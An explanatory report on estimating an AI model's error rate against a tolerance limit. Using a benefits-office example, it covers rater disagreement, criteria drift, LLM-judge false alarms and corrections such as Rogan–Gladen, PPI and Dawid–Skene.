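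A target based on majority verdicts has no such ceiling. If 13% of clinicians objected to each reply, two picked at random would agree about 77% of the time, yet the majority would accept every reply. Overruling the 13% could be acceptable on matters of style, but less so if they had noticed a danger that the others missed.

The target could also mean compliance with OpenAI's guidelines, as the automated graders judge it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among people as the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective tasks. That ceiling limits how closely a grader can be expected to match human raters, but not the share of replies it can pass. For example, a grader could pass 97% of replies even if a typical clinician objected to a quarter of them.

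OpenAI's figures do not show that this happened, because the clinicians also reviewed replies from older models and may agree more often about the newest one. But a deployer that adopts a 95% target should say whose verdict the target refers to and how often those people agree.

### Criteria that change during marking

People usually have to revise guidelines written in advance once they see real answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem criteria drift. The researchers built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks and compare the checks' results with their own verdicts. Nine practitioners tried it, most of them on a task that used a language model to extract the names of things from 100 tweets. Marking the outputs required criteria, but it also helped the practitioners work out what those criteria were.

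The criteria drifted in two ways. Practitioners added new ones when they saw a kind of fault they had not expected, and they reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model produced. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained anything but proper nouns. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items were proper nouns. Several participants changed earlier marks. One gave an output a bad mark only to stay consistent with previous marks, despite not thinking it was bad.

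The study was small and did not measure how far drift moves an error rate, but the effect could be large. Suppose the benefits office's guidelines say that any answer about a decision must mention the deadline for appeals. After 200 answers, caseworkers have flagged ten, seven of them only because the deadline was missing. They then decide that an answer needs the deadline only if the claimant asks about appealing. The error rate falls from 5% to 1.5%, and the assistant meets the limit without having changed.

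The new criterion might be better, since including a deadline in every answer could make more useful information harder to find. It might also be a convenient excuse for a common fault. The office can reduce the temptation to excuse faults by revising its criteria while marking a pilot sample, then fixing them and marking a fresh sample for the decision. If an unexpected fault appears in the second sample, caseworkers should record it under the old criteria and mark the whole sample again under the new ones. The office would then have both error rates and could explain why it preferred one.

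This solution assumes that raters eventually settle on the same criteria. In some fields, experienced people continue to apply different ones.

### When more than one rating is defensible

The traditional view is that each answer has one correct verdict and that disagreement is noise, caused by tiredness, carelessness or unclear instructions. If raters make mistakes independently, adding raters will help. For example, if each rater wrongly flags 4% of good answers, a majority of three would wrongly flag only about 0.5%.

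The rival view is that disagreement among raters can show that an answer is ambiguous or a standard is contested. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked many people whether one sentence followed from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. *STABLEVAL* (2026) contrasts older methods, which infer a single true label, with newer ones that keep the full spread of ratings.

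*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports how reliably three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four language models had written to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists used a detailed scoring guide with eight factors, practised together for 90 minutes and did not know which model had written each reply. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

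The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply set out the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

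If a deployer set the pass mark at 4, one psychiatrist would pass at least 47% of replies and the other at most 8%. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither expert's opinion. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe averaging as a policy choice. They doubt that longer training or discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical approach.

Raters also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. On the five-point scale, ratings of replies about suicidal thoughts differed from their average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, although their figure for hallucinations (the psychiatric symptom) was slightly higher.

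Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession, and each rated every reply only once, so the study cannot show whether each would score a reply the same way twice. Random error is still an unlikely explanation for 332 identical scores. A deployer could settle much of this dispute by deciding whether replies must include an explicit reminder. The psychiatrists might still disagree about whether that was a good policy, but they could probably agree on whether a reply followed it.

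*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting more information from each rater. A forced-choice task requires a rater to pick one verdict even if two seem reasonable, whereas a response-set task asks the rater to select every verdict that could reasonably apply. Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question can serve the same purpose.

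Suppose that ten of the benefits office's 1,000 answers are clearly wrong, and a careful rater could defend either verdict on another 80. If raters must pick one verdict and they call 20 of those 80 wrong, the office records an error rate of 3%. With response sets, it would learn that 1% are clearly wrong and that up to 9% could reasonably be judged wrong.

The office would still have to decide how many raters must consider an answer wrong before it counts as an error. Guerdan and colleagues describe this cut-off as a policy decision. The cut-off is separate from the tolerated error rate, which is how many errors the office accepts. The office might require a majority of raters for an unhelpful tone but only one in five for dangerous advice.

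In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters for 30% of items. They also found that forced choices underestimated how common a fault was. However, the simulations gave every possible mix of opinions the same probability, so they probably contained more borderline items than most deployers would encounter. Increasing the ratings per item from one to three improved results more than any other change the researchers tested.

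The two views lead deployers to different thresholds. If disagreement is noise, there is one true error rate, and the office can compare its best estimate with 2%. If the standard is contested, the error rate depends on whose standard the office uses. The office could then set two limits, such as 2% for answers that most raters reject and 6% for answers that any rater rejects. Jafari and colleagues also recommend stating which experts' views shaped the standard and having a person handle cases on which those experts disagree.

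The benefits office probably needs both approaches. A third caseworker can settle most disputes about entitlement by looking up the regulations, but no regulation settles whether a brisk reply is discouraging, and claimants may judge that differently from staff. Replacing people with language models would not remove disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples they marked.

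### Errors that raters miss

Raters can also agree because they have all missed the same error. This is more likely when the text is fluent, especially if the error is an omission, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Even after checking, the rate was almost four times the benefits office's limit.

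Raters may also defer to a machine's verdict. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, which they could accept or reject, while others saw none. In the main experiment, a majority of five raters applied 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they hadn't seen the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they had. The share that all five applied rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

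Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the human labels, as a deployer might. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the correct labels that a model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct. The same set of GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

The people who saw suggestions were no faster, but in most conditions they felt more confident. Agreement rose sharply, but the themes had no independent answer key, so the experiment cannot show whether the labels became more or less accurate. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that online workers may be easier to sway than specialists.

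The obvious remedy is blind double marking, in which two raters work separately without seeing each other's verdict or any automatic score. They have to see the assistant's answer, but they can first read the claimant's question and note what a correct answer must include. This takes a little longer but makes omissions easier to spot.

Double marking still needs a good dispute rule. Suppose the assistant's true error rate is 1%, and each caseworker independently catches 80% of wrong answers but also flags 1% of correct ones:

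| Method | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| One caseworker | 1.8% |
| Two caseworkers, both must flag | 0.65% |
| Two caseworkers, either may flag | 2.9% |
| Two caseworkers, with a correct ruling on every dispute | 0.97% |

Only the last method comes close to the true rate. For a sample of 523 answers, it would take about 105 hours of marking instead of 52, plus the time to settle around 12 disputes. Settling disputes won't catch errors that both caseworkers miss, and there will be more of these than the calculation assumes if fluent writing misleads both caseworkers in the same way. The office could roughly estimate how many by slipping some answers with known faults into the sample.

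## Language models as judges

Two caseworkers would need about 105 hours to mark 523 answers separately. A language model can mark all 100,000 answers in a month for a small fraction of what their time would cost, so many deployers use an LLM judge. The judge receives the question, the answer and written criteria.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that researchers turned to language models as judges because collecting human preferences was expensive and simple programs could not mark open-ended answers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that people are too slow when evaluation has to run continuously. In the 2023 paper, the judge could compare two answers or score a single answer. The benefits office needs single-answer scores because it wants to know how often its assistant is wrong.

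### Why agreement with people says little about missed faults

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. As with the melanoma app, a high score means little when faults are rare. If 2% of answers are wrong, a judge that catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the correct ones agrees with a perfect caseworker 94.7% of the time. A judge that passes every answer catches no errors but agrees 98% of the time.

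A judge's agreement with caseworkers doesn't determine the error rate it reports either. If the judge agrees with them on 98% of answers and the true error rate is 2%, it could flag anything from 0% to 4% of answers, depending on its mix of missed faults and false alarms. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

A deployer needs to know both the judge's detection rate (TPR), which is the share of faulty outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate (FPR), which is the share of acceptable outputs it flags.

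*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings when deciding whether each matched a known software flaw. In both disagreements, the judge rejected a match that the researchers had accepted. The 96% agreement rate doesn't show what share of real matches the judge missed, because that depends on how many of the 50 findings were real matches. Two misses would be 5% of the real matches if there were 40, but half if there were only four.

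Judges also differ in the mistakes they make. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the opposite. One of the three, Fanar, missed about 14 violations for every false alarm under one set of instructions and 20 under another. Adding worked examples to the instructions reduced the ratio to about five to one.

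A high detection rate can also be misleading if the judge flags nearly everything. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI agents. A judge that looked only at the outcome flagged 45% of the hard-to-see faults, but also 33% of the runs with no fault. When told to check every step, the same model caught 77% of those faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only about 55% of its flags would be right.

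Dorner and colleagues list several known biases. Models tend to rate their own outputs, longer answers and answers with lists more favourably, and to change their choice when the options are reordered. For the benefits office, the bias towards length could mean a long wrong answer passes more easily than a short correct one.

Removing a bias can make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length worsened the ranking of a set of machine-written summaries, because people had also scored the longer ones more highly. It also reports that GPT-4o mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at a setting that allows random variation. A deployer is unlikely to find and remove every bias, but it can measure how often the judge is wrong and correct the total for those errors.

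### From the judged rate to the true error rate

Suppose the benefits office's judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and 4% of the assistant's 100,000 monthly answers are wrong. The judge flags 3,200 of the 4,000 wrong answers and 4,800 of the 96,000 correct ones. The judged error rate is therefore 8%, twice the true rate, and only 40% of the 8,000 flagged answers are wrong.

In general, the judge flags a share TPR × r of all answers correctly and a share FPR × (1 − r) by mistake. Adding these gives

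judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r

Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

r = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a judged rate of 8%, r = (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 4%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that uncorrected judging makes good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better. For the office's judge, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when r is 20%. Below that, false alarms outnumber missed errors, so the judged rate is too high.

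The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when errors are rare. If that rate is 5%, the judge would flag on average 5% of a flawless assistant's answers and 6.5% of the answers from an assistant at the 2% limit, so the acceptable range covers only 1.5 percentage points. If caseworkers checked 294 correct answers and the judge had flagged 5% of them, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 2.5% and 7.5%. A judged rate of 8% could then correspond to a true error rate between 0.7% and 7.1%.

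### Testing the assistant against a limit

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same relationship into a test. The test aims to pass an assistant whose true error rate is at or above t no more than 5% of the time, while allowing for what the office does not know about its judge. For t = 2%, it would work as follows:

1. **Calibrate the judge.** Caseworkers mark a random 300 answers and find six faulty. The judge marks the same 300, which form the calibration set, and the office estimates its TPR and FPR. Suppose these are 80% and 5%. (Six faulty answers cannot give exactly 80%, but round figures keep the arithmetic simple.)
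2. **Convert the threshold.** An assistant at the 2% limit would have a judged rate of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 6.5%.
3. **Allow for uncertainty.** The office lowers this figure to account for chance in the judged sample and in its estimates of TPR and FPR.
4. **Decide.** The judge marks 10,000 other answers. The assistant passes if the share flagged is below the lowered figure.

If t′ is the converted threshold, n is the number of judged answers, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of faulty and acceptable answers in the calibration set, the pass mark is

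t′ − 1.645 × √[ t′(1 − t′)/n + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

The three terms under the square root are about 0.000006, 0.000011 and 0.000155. Together they lower the threshold by 2.2 percentage points, to about 4.3%. But a flawless assistant would score 5% on average, because the judge flags 5% of correct answers. It could pass only by chance, for instance if the calibration set made the judge's FPR look higher than it was. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, its chance of passing is about 31%.

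Marking more answers with the judge barely helps. About 90% of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of FPR, and less than 4% comes from the size of the judged sample. If the judge marked all 100,000 answers, the pass mark would rise only from 4.34% to 4.38%. More human labels or a judge with fewer false alarms would make a much larger difference:

| Change to the test | Pass mark | Average score of a flawless assistant | True error rate with an even chance of passing |
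|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 5% | None |
| 100,000 judged answers | 4.4% | 5% | None |
| 3,000 human labels, 60 of them faulty | 5.7% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Judge with an FPR of 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| TPR and FPR known exactly | 6.1% | 5% | 1.5% |

Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate TPR and FPR the "Oracle Gap". In this example, it is the difference between pass marks of 4.3% and 6.1%.

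The office could also ignore the judge and apply acceptance sampling to the 300 human labels. Under a plan that allows one error in 300, an assistant at the 2% limit would pass less than 2% of the time, and a flawless one would always pass. An assistant with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 56% of the time, compared with about 20% for the test that uses the judge. The assistant would already have failed this plan, because the calibration set contains six faulty answers. With 3,000 human labels, direct sampling would again be better, giving an even chance of passing at an error rate of 1.6%, compared with 1.0% for the test that uses the judge.

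Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. For large samples, their test rejects fewer good systems than direct sampling does only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/r + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − r)] / [r(1 − r)]

For an assistant with a 1% error rate, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 5.3, so the office's judge falls far short. A judge with a TPR of 90% would need an FPR below about 0.45%.

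The method looks better when faults are common. Feng and colleagues' main illustration uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs. Their test beats direct sampling there if the judge is good enough. They also raised a judge's TPR and lowered its FPR by combining several versions of its instructions. A deployer should compare judges or instructions on data outside the calibration set.

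The 5% guarantee is also less reliable with only six faulty answers. The guarantee includes an error term that shrinks as the calibration set grows, and Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare. If the judge caught five of the six, its true detection rate could be from 36% to more than 99%. The calculation also depends on the caseworkers' verdicts being correct, although raters disagree and miss errors.

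### Correcting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines human and judge labels without estimating TPR and FPR separately. It measures how far the judge's total is off on a small set that people have also marked, then applies the same correction to the large set:

estimated r = judged rate in the large set − (judged rate − human rate) in the labelled set

Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 300 answers that caseworkers also marked, the judge flags 21, or 7%, and the caseworkers flag nine, or 3%. The judge overcounts by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 4% = 4%.

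A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get. If they are only weakly related to the caseworkers' verdicts, their weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as ordinary PPI.

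The table applies their formulas to the office's judge to show how much the choice matters. It assumes a true error rate of 2%, 300 randomly chosen human labels and an unlimited number of judged answers. The margins of error are approximate.

| Method | 95% margin of error | Human labels alone that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.6 points | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.4 points | 66 |
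| PPI | ±2.6 points | 115 |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 points | 366 |

Two of the three corrections give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. The judge produces so many false alarms that correcting for them adds more uncertainty than the extra answers remove.

Chen and colleagues found a similar ranking on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They used human votes for 10% of the comparisons and a judge for the rest, and estimated how often one model won. The 90% confidence intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide that they gave almost no information about which model people prefer.

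*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to two versions of a system, using 48 labelled calibration cases for each. The interval for the difference between the versions included zero, and the paper concludes that so few cases cannot support a precise corrected figure.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, because it can still work when the calibration set has a different error rate from real use. Six faulty answers are too few to estimate TPR, so the office might well add faulty answers from old complaints until they made up 20% of the set. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, the judge would then miss faulty answers amounting to 4% of the set and wrongly flag another 4%. These mistakes cancel out, so PPI would make no correction and report the judged rate of 6.5% as the error rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction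 would recover the true rate of 2%, provided the judge handled the added answers in the same way as ordinary ones.

The two methods suit different designs because PPI needs a labelled set that represents the answers the office wants to judge, while the Rogan–Gladen correction needs stable detection and false-alarm rates.

Lee and colleagues also ask when their corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone. For the corrected estimate to be more precise at an error rate of 2%, a judge that was equally accurate on right and wrong answers would have to be correct more than 98.1% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where the two outcomes are much more evenly balanced, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition for that task. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

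When human labels are scarce, a deployer can get more from them by ruling out implausible values for the judge's TPR and FPR. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate r, TPR and FPR together but restrict TPR and FPR to ranges based on the labelled data. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and using separate rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. If the ranges are wrong, the estimates will have some bias, which matters more for a release decision than for a rough estimate.

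### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues set an upper limit on what any unbiased correction can achieve with randomly chosen labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, adding any number of judged answers makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. For the office's judge, ρ² is about 0.18, so 300 labels are worth at most 366, the same as in the PPI++ row of the table. The office could reach the precision of 300 human labels with about 246.

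Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit applies to the office, whose judge is right about 94.7% of the time and whose assistant is right 98% of the time. A good assistant is harder to evaluate with a judge because the judge's mistakes easily outnumber the assistant's.

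In experiments on multiple-choice questions, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. On a benchmark of chatbot answers with GPT-4 as judge, the gain sometimes came close to two but never exceeded it. The models are old, but the mathematical limit depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to that of the model it judges.

The limit is higher when marking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge given the relevant regulation might reliably spot an outdated benefit rate, even if it could not have written the whole answer. If the judge made half as many mistakes as the assistant, each human label could be worth up to four. For an assistant that is wrong on 2% of answers, the judge would have to be wrong on no more than 1%.

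### Reusing a calibration on another model

Checking a judge against people is expensive, so the office might want to keep the same TPR and FPR when it switches to a new assistant. This works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new assistant's answers. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that results when it does not. If TPR₀ and FPR₀ are the old rates, and TPR and FPR are the real rates for the new assistant, the corrected estimate is wrong by

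[r × (TPR − TPR₀) + (1 − r) × (FPR − FPR₀)] / (TPR₀ − FPR₀)

Suppose the new assistant is wrong 4% of the time, but its writing style lowers the judge's FPR from 5% to 3%. The judged rate is then 0.03 + 0.77 × 0.04 = 6.1%. Using the old rates, the office would calculate an error rate of 1.4% and conclude that the assistant was well within its limit.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18–48% among the longest third. An agent that takes more steps to do the same work could therefore look much less successful. The analysis does not establish that length caused the fall, since long runs may also involve harder tasks.

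Reusing one calibration for two models can reverse their ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with a shared calibration, the Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so a deployer relying on either estimate would have confidently chosen the less accurate model.

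The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, barely better than guessing, but 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. PPI++ with a separate calibration for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points, roughly three times the real gap.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason not to share a calibration, but sharing can also mislead when the difference is small. On maths questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind.

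The same assumption appears when one calibration covers several kinds of case. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The calibration set contained no pairs of human reviewers, but the study applied the rates from that set to those pairs and called this a "plausible but untested assumption". The benefits office would make a similar assumption if it calibrated its judge on housing questions and used it for disability benefits.

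Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits as the default. Staff check some of the new assistant's answers, chosen at random with known probabilities, and use the results to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. An answer that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts for ten. A poor judge makes the resulting estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a partly simulated test with four agents, reusing one calibration produced a largest error of 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

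An office that audits continuously also needs to avoid stopping as soon as the result looks good. In 200 simulated runs, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of up to 3,000 cases. That interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. An interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs, but was wider.

### A judge whose verdicts never reached the release gate

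A deployer can also fail to use correct verdicts from its judge. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A judge scored each test conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate determined whether the conversation passed.

Human reviewers read the conversations in full and looked for recurring faults. In one batch they found nine fault patterns, two of which the automated system had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had flagged.

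The judge's notes suggest that it detected many of these problems. It wrote 125 notes on a set of 220 conversations, and 114 of them described faults in the cart's contents or in how the agent handled order confirmation. The judge filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice" because the scoring guide had no category for such faults. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. To reply safely, the agent had to check the cart against the allergy, but the judge could record a failure only under intent, tone or personalisation.

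The gate did not use the judge's scores, so better categories alone would not have been enough. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 in which the agent responded and the judge noted a quality problem.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. This is sensible, but they did not measure how many of the judge's notes were false alarms. The judge wrote a note on 57% of the 220 conversations. Two people independently checked a sample of 80, and one found defects in 15 (19%) while the other found them in nine (11%). Unless both people missed most of the defects, a gate that acted on every note would block many good conversations.

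The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the true error rate from a gate like this one, which ignores quality. For quality faults, the gate's TPR and FPR are both zero, so the judged rate is 0 + (0 − 0) × r = 0 whatever the true rate r is, and solving for r would mean dividing zero by zero. An assistant that was wrong 2% of the time would get the same result as one that was wrong 50% of the time.

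A reported error rate of zero is informative only if the deployer has other evidence that the gate catches faults. If a gate with a known TPR of 80% flagged none of 100 random conversations, the office could put the true error rate below about 3.7%, but it would need human labels to establish the 80%. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a gate with a TPR of about 20% and no false alarms would report an error rate of 10% when half of all cases were faulty. They present this only as an illustration, because they measured the share of recurring patterns caught, not the share of individual faults.

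The study covers one company's agent for one brand, and nine patterns are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The 95% interval for two out of nine is 6% to 55%. A program generated the conversations and deliberately included many difficult situations, so the gate might catch a larger share of the faults that real customers encounter. The 23 defects also depend on one analyst's judgement. The finding that the gate was disconnected is better established, because Zhang and colleagues confirmed it in the software and the logs.

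## Indirect evidence: agreement, planted errors, complaints and appeals

The corrections for an LLM judge's mistakes all need some answers that people have labelled. An organisation with few or no trusted labels can still learn something from how often several judges agree and from errors it plants itself. After release, it can also use complaints and appeals. All of this evidence depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

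### What agreement can reveal

In the simplest case, two judges, A and B, never flag a correct answer, so everything they flag is a real fault. A batch contains 100 faults, though the office does not know this, and each judge finds 80. If B is equally likely to find the faults A caught and the faults A missed, B finds 80% of A's 80, so the two lists have 64 faults in common.

The office can then work backwards. B found 64 of the 80 faults on A's list, so B's detection rate is 80%. B's own 80 faults must therefore be 80% of the total:

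total faults = 80 × 80 / 64 = 100

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The two lists contain 96 different faults, and the calculation estimates that both judges missed another four.

If both judges learned the same outdated benefit rate, they might miss the same 20 faults. The other 80 then appear on both lists, so the estimate is 80 × 80 / 80 = 80, and the office wrongly concludes that each judge catches every fault. If the judges have different strengths, the estimate is too high, but the error is smaller. Two lists of 80 out of 100 faults must share at least 60, so the estimate cannot exceed 80 × 80 / 60, or about 107.

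False alarms can make this formula greatly overestimate the number of wrong answers. If 2,000 of 100,000 answers are wrong, and each of two judges flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, each judge flags 6,500 answers. If the judges' errors are independent, both flag about 1,525 of the same answers. The formula then gives about 27,700 wrong answers (6,500 × 6,500 / 1,525) instead of 2,000.

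Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a more general method, designed for patient records whose true contents nobody knew. It can start by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct and estimating each judge's error rates from that. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be faulty, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

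This usually takes at least three judges. Three judges can flag or pass an answer in eight combinations, and because the total number of answers is known, seven of the eight counts are free to vary. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* points out that there are also seven unknowns, which for the office would be r and each judge's TPR and FPR. The counts are just enough to solve for these, so none is left to test whether the judges' mistakes are independent.

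Two judges give only three free counts for five unknowns. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter solved this by using two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six free counts for six unknowns. The benefits office could treat housing and disability questions as its two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions: the populations have different rates, each test performs equally well in both, and the tests' errors are independent among cases with the same true state. The second assumption would fail if a judge were less accurate on disability questions than on housing questions.

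The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which most verdicts are wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's model to LLM judges without trusted labels, and chose the solution that agreed more with the majority vote. This method fails if most of the judges make the same mistake.

The veterinary study *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* compares four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measure the same biological process, so the analysis adds terms that allow their errors to be correlated. Each term is another unknown to estimate. Two language models trained on much of the same text are probably like those two tests, so their errors may be correlated too.

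### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and size, so buying two good judges from different suppliers may not help much.

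They also used some models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. This method counts a wrong answer as correct when the judge made the same mistake, and each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself.

Models' mistakes also overlap in law, which is closer to benefits advice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

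Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli treated the majority verdict of 100 people as correct. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth

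k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

independent votes. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

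Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and each judge was wrong about a third of the time. Unanimous verdicts on benefits answers may therefore be more reliable than they were on these sentences. But the panel was worth only two to two and a half independent votes on every task, including one where it was right 93% of the time.

If the misses of the office's two judges had the same correlation, 0.39, their lists would share about 70 faults instead of 64. Together, the judges would miss about ten faults, and the formula's estimate would fall from 100 to 91, which accounts for only one of those ten.

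*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because models share training data, benchmarks and methods. Agreement then gives a range for the error rate instead of a single figure. If two judges raise no false alarms, the true number of faults is at least the number of different faults they list between them, but their verdicts set no useful maximum.

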